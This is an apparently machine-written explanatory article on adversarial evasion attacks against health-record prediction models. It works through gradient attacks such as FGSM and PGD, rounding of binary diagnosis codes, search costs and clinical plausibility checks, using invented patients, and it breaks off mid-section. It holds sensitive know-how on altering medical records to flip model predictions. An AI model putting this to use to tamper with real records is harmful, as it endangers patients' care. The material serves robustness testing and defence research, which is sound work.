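# Adversarial attacks on health-record models: binary codes and continuous measurements

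## What does a prediction model read from a health record, and what is an adversarial attack on it?

Electronic health records hold each patient's diagnoses, prescriptions, laboratory results and vital signs. A clinical prediction model is a program fitted to many past records. It takes a new patient's record and returns a number, such as the probability that the patient will die in hospital. An adversarial attack on such a model is a deliberate, limited change to the record that makes the prediction wrong.

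Most standard attack methods come from work on images, where every input is the brightness of a pixel and can go up or down a little. A health record mixes measured quantities, such as the sodium in a blood sample, with yes/no entries, such as whether a doctor recorded diabetes. This mixture causes much of the difficulty in attacking and defending health-record models.

### A patient and her codes

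An invented patient, a 71-year-old woman, visits a clinic for a routine appointment in March. Her doctor records type 2 diabetes and high blood lipids, and a blood test shows that her sodium is 140 millimoles per litre (mmol/L). The doctor has no reason to measure her lactate, a by-product of metabolism that rises when tissues run short of oxygen. In June she arrives at an emergency department short of breath. The doctors record diabetes and heart failure, prescribe the diuretic furosemide, and test both her sodium and her lactate. Her sodium is 132 mmol/L and her lactate is 2.5 mmol/L.

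Each diagnosis enters the record as a code from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization (WHO) publishes. The CDC, the US federal public-health agency, maintains a national version called ICD-10-CM, in which E11.9 means type 2 diabetes without complications and I50.9 means unspecified heart failure. The newest international edition, ICD-11, took effect in January 2022. It has more than 17,000 diagnostic categories, and 132 countries are at some stage of adopting it, according to WHO's *ICD-11 Fact Sheet* (2026).

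The list of diagnosis codes is long and changes over time. An archived web page, *icd10 resources*, gives 14,025 codes for ICD-9-CM, the older American version, and 68,069 for ICD-10-CM. Revenue Cycle Advisor's *FY 2027 ICD-10 code sets released* (2026) reports that the revision that took effect on October 1, 2026 added 190 codes and deleted 30.

### Turning the record into numbers

A model needs every record in the same format. Codes are usually represented with binary (multi-hot) coding, which has one column for each code in the vocabulary, set to 1 if the code was recorded at that visit and 0 if not. *RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) used this format to predict heart failure, after merging related codes into 615 groups covering diagnoses, drugs and procedures. Across some 14 million visits, the average visit had about three codes, so a typical row held about three 1s and 612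 0s.

A 0 means only that nobody recorded the code. The patient's blood lipids probably didn't improve between March and June, but the emergency doctors were focused on other problems and didn't record the code, so the entry changes from 1 to 0.

One-hot coding also uses 0s and 1s, but it represents a single variable with one column for each category. In a valid record, exactly one of these columns equals 1, whereas any number of diagnosis columns can be 1 together. If the type of visit can be clinic, emergency or planned admission, the patient's March clinic visit is coded as 1, 0, 0 and her June emergency visit as 0, 1, 0.

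Measurements come in different units, so researchers rescale them. Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, used min-max scaling on intensive-care records:

scaled value = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

The minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest values of that measurement across all patients and times. If sodium ranges from 120 to 160 mmol/L, the patient's June value becomes (132 − 120) / 40 = 0.30. If lactate ranges from 0 to 10, her lactate value becomes 0.25. Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2017), in *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data*, instead subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation. The choice affects how to interpret an attack result, because a change of 0.1 is a tenth of the observed range under the first method and a tenth of a standard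 deviation under the second.

Nobody ordered a lactate test in March, but the column still needs a number. Harutyunyan and colleagues fill such gaps with the patient's previous value or, if there isn't one, a preset "normal" value. Suppose that value is 1.0 mmol/L, or 0.10 after scaling. The model can't distinguish this filler from a real normal result, so researchers add a missingness mask, a binary column for each measurement that holds 1 where someone took it and 0 where the value is a filler. The mask can also help prediction by itself, because which tests doctors order partly reflects what they suspect. Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values*, found that how often a measurement was missing correlated with whether patients died and with their diagnoses.

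With a vocabulary cut down to four diagnoses and one drug, the whole record looks like this:

| Column | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes (E11.9) | 1 | 1 |
| High blood lipids (E78.5) | 1 | 0 |
| Heart failure (I50.9) | 0 | 1 |
| Pneumonia (J18.9) | 0 | 0 |
| Furosemide | 0 | 1 |
| Visit type: clinic | 1 | 0 |
| Visit type: emergency | 0 | 1 |
| Visit type: planned admission | 0 | 0 |
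| Sodium, scaled | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Lactate, scaled | 0.10 (filler) | 0.25 |
| Mask: sodium | 1 | 1 |
| Mask: lactate | 0 | 1 |

Of these 24 numbers, only the four in the sodium and lactate rows can take values between 0 and 1.

### MIMIC-III

Much of the research on attacking health-record models uses one database, MIMIC-III. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes its records of 38,597 adult patients, which cover 49,785 hospital admissions from 2001 to 2012 involving the critical-care units of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. An average admission has 380 laboratory measurements and several thousand bedside observations, and the patient died in hospital in 11.5% of adult admissions. Researchers can use the whole database after completing a course on protecting human subjects and signing a data-use agreement,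 which largely explains its popularity.

MIMIC-III's diagnosis codes are ICD-9 codes, because American providers did not switch to ICD-10 until October 1, 2015, according to CDC's *International Classification of Diseases, (ICD-10-CM/PCS) Transition*. Johnson and colleagues class the codes as billing data. The codes lack timestamps, as Harutyunyan and colleagues point out, so each one applies to a whole hospital stay, whereas a sodium value belongs to a particular hour. Results on MIMIC-III are about one Boston hospital, and the records stop in 2012.

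Harutyunyan and colleagues built a widely reused benchmark from it. They turned 17 variables into 76 columns per hour through one-hot coding, scaling and masks. Their task of predicting death from the first 48 hours therefore gives the model 3,648 numbers per patient. *Geometric Characterisation and Structured Trajectory Surrogates for Clinical Dataset Condensation* (2026) also starts from public benchmark code, but drops duplicate columns and keeps 60 per hour. Of those 60, 27 are one-hot columns for the Glasgow Coma Scale, a bedside score of consciousness, and one is a binary column for capillary refill (how quickly colour returns to pressed skin). So even in a dataset of hourly vital signs, nearly half the columns are yes/no entries, not counting the mask.

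### What counts as an attack

Here x is the record as a list of numbers, y is the true outcome and f is the model. An adversarial example is an altered record x′ = x + δ for which f(x′) ≠ y, where someone has deliberately chosen the change δ and kept it small or plausible by some stated standard. Researchers normally start from records whose outcomes the model predicts correctly. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters only the input to the trained model. Tampering with the training data is a separate problem.

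People run such attacks either to model a malicious actor who has access to the record and would gain from a wrong prediction, or to find inputs where the model is fragile. Sun and colleagues had the second purpose. They searched for the smallest changes that would flip a prediction of death or survival, in order to tell clinicians which measurements to double-check, since an accidental laboratory error in the same place could also flip the prediction.

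The purpose affects how much knowledge to grant the attacker. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute its gradients. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on tabular data, uses this setting because it exposes the worst case. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. *MedAttacker* (Ye, Luo and colleagues, 2021) argues that this is the realistic setting for health care, where companies train on private data and sell predictions through a cloud service. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge of the model. The white-box setting suits a hospital that tests its own model, because the hospital has the parameters, but it may credit an outside attacker with far too much knowledge.

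### How large is the change?

The perturbation budget, usually written ε, is the largest change an attack may make. He and colleagues distinguish two ways of posing the attacker's problem. A bounded attack fixes the budget and does as much harm as possible within it:

maximise the model's error on x + δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

An unbounded attack fixes the harm and looks for the smallest change that causes it:

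minimise ‖δ‖, subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y

Both need a way to measure the size of δ, and four norms are in common use. L0 counts the entries that changed, L1 adds up the absolute changes, L2 takes their Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squares), and L-infinity takes the largest absolute change. Suppose someone alters the patient's June visit by raising sodium from 132 to 135 mmol/L and lowering lactate from 2.5 to 1.5, which are changes of +0.075 and −0.10 on the scaled columns. They could instead delete the heart-failure code, a change of −1, or make all three changes.

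| Norm | Sodium and lactate | Heart-failure code | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| L1 | 0.175 | 1 | 1.175 |
| L2 | 0.125 | 1 | 1.008 |
| L-infinity | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |

Deleting the code is the smaller change by L0 but the larger by the other three norms, and eight times larger by L2. All four norms are valid, but they measure different things, and studies use different ones. Ye and colleagues, who attack codes, set the budget as a number of code changes. They count swapping one diagnosis for another as one change, although it flips two entries in multi-hot columns. Sun and colleagues, who attack measurements, penalise the L1 norm during the search, then report the largest change and the share of entries changed. Budgets from the two studies can't be compared directly.

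### Following the gradient

A white-box attacker still has to decide which entries to move, and in which direction. Suppose a hospital predicts death with a logistic regression that uses three of the patient's June columns:

z = −0.35 + 0.6 × (heart failure) − 2 × (sodium) + 3 × (lactate)

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Her values give z = 0.4 and a probability p of about 0.60. The hospital flags anyone above 0.5, so it flags her. Suppose she later dies, which makes the flag correct.

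The gradient of the output with respect to the input is a list of slopes, one per column. Each slope is how fast p changes as that column changes and the others stay fixed. For this patient, the slope is 0.72 for lactate and −0.48 for sodium. Raising her scaled lactate by 0.01, which is 0.1 mmol/L, would raise p by about 0.007. In training, software uses gradients to adjust the model's parameters while the data stay fixed, but an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and uses gradients to adjust the data.

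In practice attackers use the gradient of the loss J, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and ∇ₓ J for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The method keeps only the sign of each slope and moves every entry by the full ε in that direction. It can ignore the sizes of the slopes because an L-infinity budget limits each entry separately, so moving one entry doesn't reduce how far the others can move. With ε = 0.1, and with the heart-failure code left unchanged for now, the patient's sodium goes from 0.30 to 0.40 (136 mmol/L) and her lactate from 0.25 to 0.15 (1.5 mmol/L). The score z falls to −0.1 and p to about 0.475, so the model no longer flags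 her.

For a logistic regression, FGSM does as much harm as any change within the same L-infinity limit can. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Changing each pixel by up to 0.25 (ε = 0.25) raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

Their explanation for such collapses is that small changes add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, FGSM shifts the score by ε × m × n, which grows with the number of inputs even though no entry moves by more than ε. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels itself out. For the 3,648 numbers of the MIMIC-III benchmark, an average weight of 0.05 and an ε of 0.01 give a shift of 1.8, enough to lower a predicted probability from 0.60 to about 0.19. This calculation assumes that every entry can change by 0.01, but most entries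 in a health record cannot.

Neural networks are not linear, so the slopes change as the input moves, and one big step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard strong attack:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

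The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which moves the result to the nearest point in the permitted set. With α = 0.04 and a budget of 0.1, the patient's sodium goes from 0.30 to 0.34, then 0.38, then 0.42, which exceeds the budget, so the projection moves it back to 0.40. PGD therefore ends exactly where FGSM did on the logistic regression, but on a neural network it often finds a more effective attack than FGSM does. Attackers usually start PGD from a random point within the budget to avoid getting stuck. The same loop started from the original record is called the basic iterative method.

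Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses were nearly the same every time. They conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone will do much better. Their evidence comes from two sets of small images, in which the attack could change every pixel to any value within ε of the original. When applied to all three of the patient's columns, the same method changes the heart-failure entry from 1 to 0.96 in its first step, which is not a possible value because a doctor either records a diagnosis code or doesn't.

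## Why can a diagnosis code not be nudged like a laboratory value?

A heart-failure entry of 0.96 can look like a technical fault that rounding would repair. But an attack can owe its success to the fraction, and a model with two inputs is enough to show it. Suppose a hospital predicts death from scaled lactate (L) and the heart-failure code (D):

z = −1.2 + 2.0 × L + 1.5 × D

The model flags a patient when z is above 0. One patient has a lactate of 3.0 mmol/L, so L = 0.3, and a heart-failure code, so D = 1. Her score z is 0.9, so the model flags her. Suppose she later dies, which makes the flag correct. An attacker then succeeds by removing the flag. Both slopes are positive, so FGSM with a budget of 0.3 lowers both inputs by 0.3.

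| Record | L | D | z | Flagged? | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3 | 1 | 0.9 | yes | 0 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | −0.15 | no | 0.3 |
| FGSM, then rounding | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | yes | 0.3 |
| Code deleted, lactate unchanged | 0.3 | 0 | −0.6 | no | 1 |

FGSM lowers z to −0.15, but only by setting D to 0.7, and a patient can't have seven-tenths of a diagnosis. Rounding D to 1 brings z back above 0. Deleting the code and leaving the lactate alone gives z = −0.6 and a record that could exist in a hospital. FGSM can't delete the code, because that changes D by 1 and the budget is 0.3. With the code present, z is at least 0.3 at any lactate value, so deleting the code is the only attack that works on this patient. An evaluation that used unmodified FGSM would count an impossible record as a success, and one that rounded D afterwards would wrongly rate the prediction as safe.

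A larger budget ε doesn't solve the problem, because the deletion requires an ε of 1, which also allows every measurement to move across its whole range. Sodium, for example, could go from 120 to 160 mmol/L.

### Rounding the fractions

Researchers who attack malware detectors met this problem early, because their inputs are also 0s and 1s. Each entry records whether a program has some feature, such as a call to a particular system function. Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, let the entries take any value between 0 and 1 during many FGSM steps, then rounded them at the end. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, describe the two usual ways to round. Deterministic rounding turns values of 0.5 or more into 1 and lower values into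 0. Randomized rounding turns 0.7 into 1 with a probability of 70%, and otherwise into 0.

Neither deterministic nor randomized rounding fits well with an L-infinity budget. Deterministic rounding returns every code to its original value if the budget is below 0.5, and flips every code that FGSM has moved if the budget is just above 0.5. In RETAIN's format of 615 columns, a typical visit has about 612 absent codes, so if the gradient pushes half of them upwards, the attack adds some 300 diagnoses to one visit. Randomized rounding has no such threshold. With ε = 0.3, it would delete the example patient's code in 30% of attempts, but it would also add about 92 diagnoses in the same visit. Rounding after every step of PGD leaves the code unchanged when the steps are small, because a step of 0.04 takes it from 1 to 0.96 and rounding returns it to 1 before the next step.

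Jafari and Shameli-Sendi got better results by treating the fractions as a ranking. Their "prioritized" rounding sorts the entries by how far the continuous attack moved them, then fully switches one at a time, checking the model after each switch and stopping at the first error. They tested it on 3,104 malicious Android apps with 10,000 binary features each, starting from the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest L2 change that fools a model. Against a network without defences, the attack succeeded on 100% of the apps with prioritized rounding and on 49.45% with the better of the two older methods.

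Much of that gap comes from using the L2 norm. Changing ten entries by 0.1 each gives a smaller L2 norm (0.32) than changing one entry by 1 (L2 = 1), so the attack makes many small fractional changes, which ordinary rounding reverses. When Jafari and Shameli-Sendi started instead from an attack that minimises the number of changed entries, the better of the older methods still succeeded on 94.88% of the apps.

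An earlier comparison, *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019), concluded that the choice of rounding "matters little". The two findings are probably compatible, because the earlier comparison used the multi-step FGSM attacks of Al-Dujaili and colleagues. Multi-step FGSM moves every entry by the same fixed amount at each step, so after enough steps most entries should reach 0 or 1, leaving little to round.

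Malware is an imperfect stand-in for health records, although the arithmetic of rounding is the same for both. Al-Dujaili and colleagues only let the attacker add features, because removing one could break the program, whereas a diagnosis can be removed from a record as easily as it can be added.

### The smallest possible change

The smallest change to a code has size 1 under all four norms. Changing a category alters two one-hot columns, so the change is larger under every norm except L-infinity. Recoding the June visit from emergency to clinic has an L0 and an L1 of 2, an L2 of √2 (about 1.41), and an L-infinity of 1.

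Unlike a diagnosis code, which is either 0 or 1, a measurement has no smallest change. He, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, argue that because of this difference, a small L2 budget severely restricts changes of category, while a large one permits disproportionate changes in other features. With min-max scaling, deleting one code produces the same L2 distance as shifting 100 measurements by a tenth of their range each, and changing the visit type produces the same distance as shifting 200. Moving sodium from one end of its range to the other produces a distance of 1, which is less than changing the visit type.

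None of these equivalences has a clinical meaning. A clerk could enter the wrong visit type by accident, but nobody accidentally shifts 200 laboratory values in the direction that fools a model. The norm measures distance between columns of numbers, and the coding scheme sets the distance between two categories regardless of how different they are clinically.

### When the slope misleads

In the two-input model, the slope of z for the heart-failure code is 1.5, and deleting the code lowers z by exactly 1.5. The gradient was accurate, and FGSM failed because its step was the wrong size. With a neural network, the slope can also be a wrong estimate of how much deleting a code changes z.

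*Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* (2022) points out that attackers who rank flips by gradient assume the slope stays constant from 0 to 1. *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple counterexample using a rectified linear unit, a common neural-network component that outputs 0 for negative inputs and otherwise returns its input unchanged. Its computed slope at 0 is 0, so an attacker would ignore the flip from 0 to 1, even though that flip raises the output by 1.

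Two codes can also matter only in combination. Suppose a and b stand for two drugs that are safe separately and dangerous together, and a model scores the danger as:

z = 4ab − 1

Suppose a model computes z = 4ab − 1, where a and b record whether a patient takes each of two drugs (1 for yes, 0 for no). For a patient who takes neither, z = −1. The slope for a is 4b and the slope for b is 4a, so both are 0. Adding either drug alone leaves z at −1, but adding both raises it to 3 and flips the prediction. An attacker who follows the gradient therefore misses this attack, as does one who tries each change on its own and keeps the best.

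Wu and colleagues propose integrated gradients, which average the slope over several points between the present value and the new one. For the rectified linear unit, the average is 1, which is correct. The method can also detect the interaction if a and b move from 0 to 1 together. The slope for each then rises from 0 to 4 and averages 2, and the two averages add up to the true increase of 4. Wu and colleagues move all the absent entries together when they score additions. With thousands of codes, though, the intermediate records describe a patient with a fraction of every known disease. No training record looked like that, so the slopes at those points may not reliably indicate the effect of adding a code.

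How often interactions matter depends on the model and the data. *EvA* (2025) looked for them in neural networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers in a citation network, where each possible link is a 0 or a 1. In one such network, it found several cases per node in which the gradient wrongly predicted the effect of a single flip, or in which two flips together had the opposite effect to each alone. The paper also compared a gradient attack with an evolutionary search, which keeps a pool of candidate changes and repeatedly recombines and mutates the best ones. The gradient attack did better when it could change only one link, but the evolutionary search did better with two or more. With up to ten changes allowed, the gradient attack failed on 16 nodes and the evolutionary search on 2. These networks pass information along links, which makes interactions likely, so the result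 may overstate the problem for a model of diagnosis codes.

### Counting the possible attacks

If slopes can mislead, the only sure method is to try every set of changes. The heart-failure data of Ye and colleagues contain 8,692 different ICD-9 codes, and their main experiments allow five changes. For a single visit, the number of ways to choose five codes to flip is:

(8,692 × 8,691 × 8,690 × 8,689 × 8,688) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 4 × 10¹⁷

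A computer that tested a million sets per second would need about 13,000 years to test them all. Ye and colleagues let the attacker reach 20 visits, which raises the number of sets to about 10²⁴.

Restricting the attack greatly reduces this number. Ye and colleagues only replace codes that are already present, each with one of at most ten alternatives from the same category. At their average of 4.24 codes per visit, 20 visits hold about 85 codes. There are 33 million ways to choose five of those codes and up to 100,000 ways to replace each set of five, so there are about 3 × 10¹² possible attacks, which is still too many to test for every patient.

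The usual shortcut is greedy search, which tries every single change, keeps the best one, and repeats. Five rounds over 8,692 codes take 43,450 tests. Greedy search would miss the pair of drugs above, but one experiment suggests that this may not matter much in practice. *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data* describes the general problem as NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the number of codes. The paper then attacks a recurrent neural network that predicts heart disease from the records of 7,314 patients, with 4,130 possible codes at each of up to 200 visits. Greedy search flipped every prediction with an average of 1.00 code changes.

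An attack that chose codes by gradient alone needed between 3.06 and 6.35 changes on average, depending on how many candidates it considered per round. Part of the difference between this attack and greedy search comes from the set-up. The gradient attack could change several codes in one round, and greedy search had an hour, while the other methods had a minute. An attack that used the gradient only to shortlist codes, and then tested each one, needed about two changes. So the gradient carried useful information about these records, but it was unreliable for making the final choice of which code to flip.

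The figure of 4 × 10¹⁷ describes the work needed to prove that no set of five changes works, which a defender would want to know. An attacker needs only one working set, and in this experiment single changes that worked were common enough to find. However, the attack was not limited to medically plausible codes, and that limit would rule out some of the easily found changes.

### Where to change, and by how much

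Binary codes are hard to change in small steps, but changing them takes fewer decisions. Once an attacker has chosen a code, the only possible change is to switch it between 0 and 1. With a categorical variable, the attacker must also choose which other category to use, and with a measurement, the direction and size of the change.

A second patient in the two-input model has no heart-failure code and a lactate of 8.0 mmol/L, so L = 0.8 and z = 0.4, and the model flags him. Lowering his lactate to just under 6.0 would remove the flag. A rule made for codes, which replaces x with 1 − x, would lower his lactate to 2.0. This also removes the flag, but it moves the lactate three times as far as necessary. If a patient's scaled lactate were 0.5, the same rule would change nothing.

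*Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data* (2019) introduced LAVA, an attack on codes that uses saliency scores to decide which entries to change. Wang, Tang and colleagues later wrote in *RADAR*, a paper about detecting adversarial health records, that LAVA "only works for binary-coded features" and does not apply to continuous or categorical ones. They based this on how LAVA codes its inputs and did not run it on continuous data. They compared their own attack with that of Sun and colleagues instead.

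The remark fairly describes an attack that outputs a list of entries to flip, but it doesn't hold for saliency scores in general. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which *SurvAttack* (2024) discusses alongside LAVA, selects and changes image pixels, which have continuous values. As Wu and colleagues describe it, the attack ranks inputs by how strongly each affects each output, then follows that ranking and changes the input in very small steps until the prediction flips. The number of steps therefore determines the size of the change. An attack on codes could use the same steps to change continuous measurements.

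Ranking codes and measurements together is harder, and here Wang and colleagues' position is stronger than their stated reason suggests. For the first patient, lactate has a slope of 2.0 and the heart-failure code a slope of 1.5, so ranking by slope puts lactate first. But her scaled lactate can fall by at most 0.3, which lowers z by 0.6, whereas deleting the code lowers z by 1.5. A score that works for both kinds of input has to multiply the slope by the distance the input can move. That distance is always 1 for binary data, so an attack designed for codes can leave it out.

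### An attack presented as laboratory noise

The same distinction matters when interpreting *Sex-Stratified Machine Learning for the Prediction of Post-COVID Condition* (Krivonosov, Pazukhina and colleagues, 2026). The study followed 1,006 adults after treatment for COVID-19 in a Moscow hospital network and trained models to predict who would still have symptoms about six months later. It then applied FGSM with ε = 0.1 and PGD with ε = 0.3, describing the perturbations as "mimicking plausible laboratory measurement noise".

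The models' inputs are age, smoking status and about a dozen yes/no comorbidities, such as hypertension and asthma. Age is the only continuous input, and there are no laboratory values.

The methods section doesn't state whether the attacks kept the yes/no entries fixed, changed them to fractions, or rounded them afterwards. If the entries stayed fixed, the attacks changed only age. The quartiles in the paper suggest a standard deviation of roughly 14 years, so an ε of 0.1 would change a patient's age by about a year and a half. Rounding to the nearest valid value would have had the same result, because neither budget is large enough to move an entry halfway from 0 to 1. If the entries did take fractional values, the models were scoring patients with entries such as 0.9 for hypertension, when only 0 and 1 are valid. Laboratory noise doesn't change a patient's age or turn a diagnosis into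 a fraction.

The results are also odd because PGD, supposedly the stronger attack, did less damage than FGSM. Krivonosov and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who developed the condition above a random patient who didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their best model, a graph neural network, averaged 0.589 before the attacks, 0.503 under FGSM and 0.536 under PGD. PGD took 20 steps of 0.01, so unless it started from a random point, it could move an entry by at most 0.2, not the full 0.3 it was allowed. But 0.2 is still twice as far as FGSM could move an entry.

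This could be due to chance or to a fault in the attack's set-up. The model was barely better than guessing before the attack, and the average drop in AUC under FGSM was 0.086, while the margins on the AUC values under FGSM ranged from 0.035 to 0.122. The study therefore gives little evidence about measurement noise, and that evidence can't be separated from the effect of how the yes/no entries were handled. A more suitable test for these inputs would leave age unchanged and flip each comorbidity about as often as hospital staff miss it or record it by mistake.

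## When is an altered record still clinically plausible?

Deleting a heart-failure code leaves a record that could exist, because most patients have no such code. But the patient from the June emergency visit also takes furosemide, and a doctor reading the altered record might wonder why. Papers on these attacks describe altered records as "imperceptible", "valid" or "realistic", and these words cover at least four standards: the change is small, the rules permit each value, the record resembles real data, or a clinician would accept it. An altered record can meet any one of these standards and fail the other three.

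### Four standards, four records

The examples below alter the 71-year-old's June record, with a second sodium result of 132 mmol/L added two hours after the first. The rules permit any sodium value from 120 to 160 mmol/L, the range of the training data.

| Alteration | Small change? | Permitted values? | Resembles the data? | Clinician accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-failure entry from 1 to 0.96 | yes | no | no | no |
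| The two sodium results from 132 and 132 to 120 and 160 | no | yes | no | no |
| Age from 71 to 300 | no | no | yes | no |
| Both sodium results from 132 to 105 | no | no | no | yes |

In the second row, each sodium value is within range, so a rule that checks one value at a time accepts both. But sodium doesn't rise by 40 mmol/L in two hours, and a clinician would suspect a mislabelled sample. In the third row, a 300-year-old resembles many rows of MIMIC-III because its makers shifted the birth dates of patients over 89 to protect their privacy, which makes them appear to be about 300 years old. In the last row, a sodium of 105 mmol/L is below anything in the training data, but heart failure and diuretics can both lower sodium, and hospitals treat patients with values that low.

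None of the four standards guarantees that the new prediction is wrong, because it is judged against the original patient's outcome. An altered record with a sodium of 105 describes a much sicker woman, for whom a prediction of death might be correct.

Researchers sometimes use a small budget as evidence of clinical realism. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) scales every feature from −1 to 1 and describes changes of 0.1 to 0.3 as minor measurement errors or natural physiological variation. On that scale, 0.3 is 15% of a feature's range. For sodium between 120 and 160 mmol/L, that is 6 mmol/L, enough to turn a normal 138 into a low 132. For age between 20 and 80, it is nine years, and age has no natural physiological variation. The paper also tests larger changes, such as changing an age of 20 to 60. It says people could easily spot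 these, but includes them partly because an online service may have no clinician who can check.

### A formula that exposes an edit

Some measurements are linked by chemistry. The acidity of blood (pH) depends on its bicarbonate (HCO3, in mmol/L) and on the pressure of carbon dioxide in arterial blood (PaCO2, in mmHg):

pH = 6.1 + log₁₀( HCO3 / (0.03 × PaCO2) )

With a bicarbonate of 24 and a PaCO2 of 40, the fraction is 24 / 1.2 = 20. Its logarithm is 1.30, so the pH is 7.40. If an attack raises PaCO2 to 50 and leaves the other two values alone, the fraction becomes 24 / 1.5 = 16, its logarithm is 1.20, and the pH should be 7.30. The record still gives 7.40. All three recorded values are common in hospital patients, but anyone who applies the formula can tell that at least one of them is wrong.

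The attacker can repair the record by lowering the pH to 7.30 or by raising bicarbonate to 30, which brings the fraction back to 20. A pH of 7.30 with normal bicarbonate suggests that carbon dioxide rose within hours, whereas a bicarbonate of 30 suggests that the kidneys have had days to compensate. Either repair changes a second value, so the repaired record is further from the original by L0, L1 and L2 than the unrepaired one. If both the repaired and unrepaired records fool the model, an attack that minimises any of these distances will produce the inconsistent, unrepaired record.

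A check on this formula needs some tolerance because laboratories round their results. Multiplying PaCO2 by a factor r changes the calculated pH by −log₁₀(r), so a tolerance of 0.02 lets an attacker move PaCO2 from 40 to about 41.9 undetected. Blood-gas analysers measure pH and PaCO2 and calculate bicarbonate from them, so the three values agree closely. If the bicarbonate comes from a separate blood sample, the values in genuine records agree less closely and the tolerance has to be wider.

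Formulas can also link yes/no columns. The Glasgow Coma Scale total is the sum of scores for eye opening, speech and movement. In a one-hot format, an attack that lowers the movement score by one point has to switch two columns for movement and two more for the total.

### Rules about codes and visits

Rules about codes are usually looser. Under ICD-10-CM, coders should not record type 1 and type 2 diabetes together, so adding type 1 to the patient's June visit would break a rule. But many real patients have both codes at different visits, because a doctor revises the diagnosis or someone selects the wrong menu entry. A check that rejected every history with both codes would therefore reject real patients.

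Some codes overlap in meaning. ICD-10-CM has a combined code, I11.0, for hypertensive heart disease with heart failure, and coders add a second code for the type of heart failure. If the June record held both I11.0 and I50.9 and an attacker deleted only I50.9, the remaining I11.0 would still indicate heart failure.

Across visits, a deletion is usually easier to hide than an addition. A code can disappear without tampering, as the patient's code for high blood lipids did between March and June, but an added diagnosis should be reflected in other entries. Suppose someone adds type 2 diabetes to the record of a man whose glucose has been normal every year for ten years. The code is compatible with those results if he takes metformin, a common diabetes drug, because treatment can keep glucose normal. Most healthy people also have normal results and don't take the drug. Only the combination of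 the code, normal results and no drug looks wrong, so a check that compares entries two at a time would miss it. Even this combination is possible for a while, since some people with type 2 diabetes return to normal glucose after losing weight.

Other rules concern order. A complication of surgery can't precede the operation, and a patient who has died can't attend a clinic.

Some features, such as a date of birth, should not change. In *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) tested whether standard attacks leave such features alone. One of these attacks, DeepFool, approximates the model as linear and moves the input just far enough to change the prediction. DeepFool altered 6,513 records from a census dataset to attack a neural network, changing the person's race in 648 of them, sex in 345 and marital status in 1,096. FGSM,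 PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack changed none of these features, but the researchers don't count this as a success, because those attacks were unable to change one-hot categories.

In a criminal-justice dataset, DeepFool changed one man's age from 80 to 18 but left his age category at "greater than 45". In another man's record, it changed both fields consistently, probably by coincidence. The study left out an attack method that takes rules for keeping related fields consistent as input, because it needs domain knowledge that was not available for these datasets. For health records, someone with clinical training would have to write the rules.

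### Normal is not the same as possible

He and colleagues also checked for permitted values, using a diabetes dataset with eight measurements per patient. One patient was 24 years old, with a body mass index (BMI) of 30.2 and a glucose of 86 mg/dL two hours after a test dose of sugar. LowProFool, an attack designed for tabular data, raised the BMI to 67.1, the glucose to 199 and the age to almost 42. A real patient had a BMI of 67.1, the highest in the dataset, although He and colleagues call that value unrealistic. The change is unrealistic, because a person 1.6 metres tall would have gone from 77 to 172 kilograms and aged nearly 18 years. The new glucose value is also only 1 mg/dL below the threshold for diabetes, so the model may well have been right to predict diabetes for the altered patient.

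Several of the study's limits describe normal values, such as 16 to 166 units for insulin. DeepFool lowered another patient's insulin from 45 to 13.4, and He and colleagues class the result as not feasible. Sick people often have values outside the normal range, so a hospital that used normal ranges as limits would reject the records of many patients its model is supposed to identify. The limits should cover the much wider range of values a living patient can have.

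### Four measures and what they miss

To put numbers on how noticeable a change is, He and colleagues define four measures. Proximity is the distance between the altered record x′ and the original x, by the L1, L2 or L-infinity norm. Sparsity is the number of changed entries, or L0. The other two take account of how the data vary:

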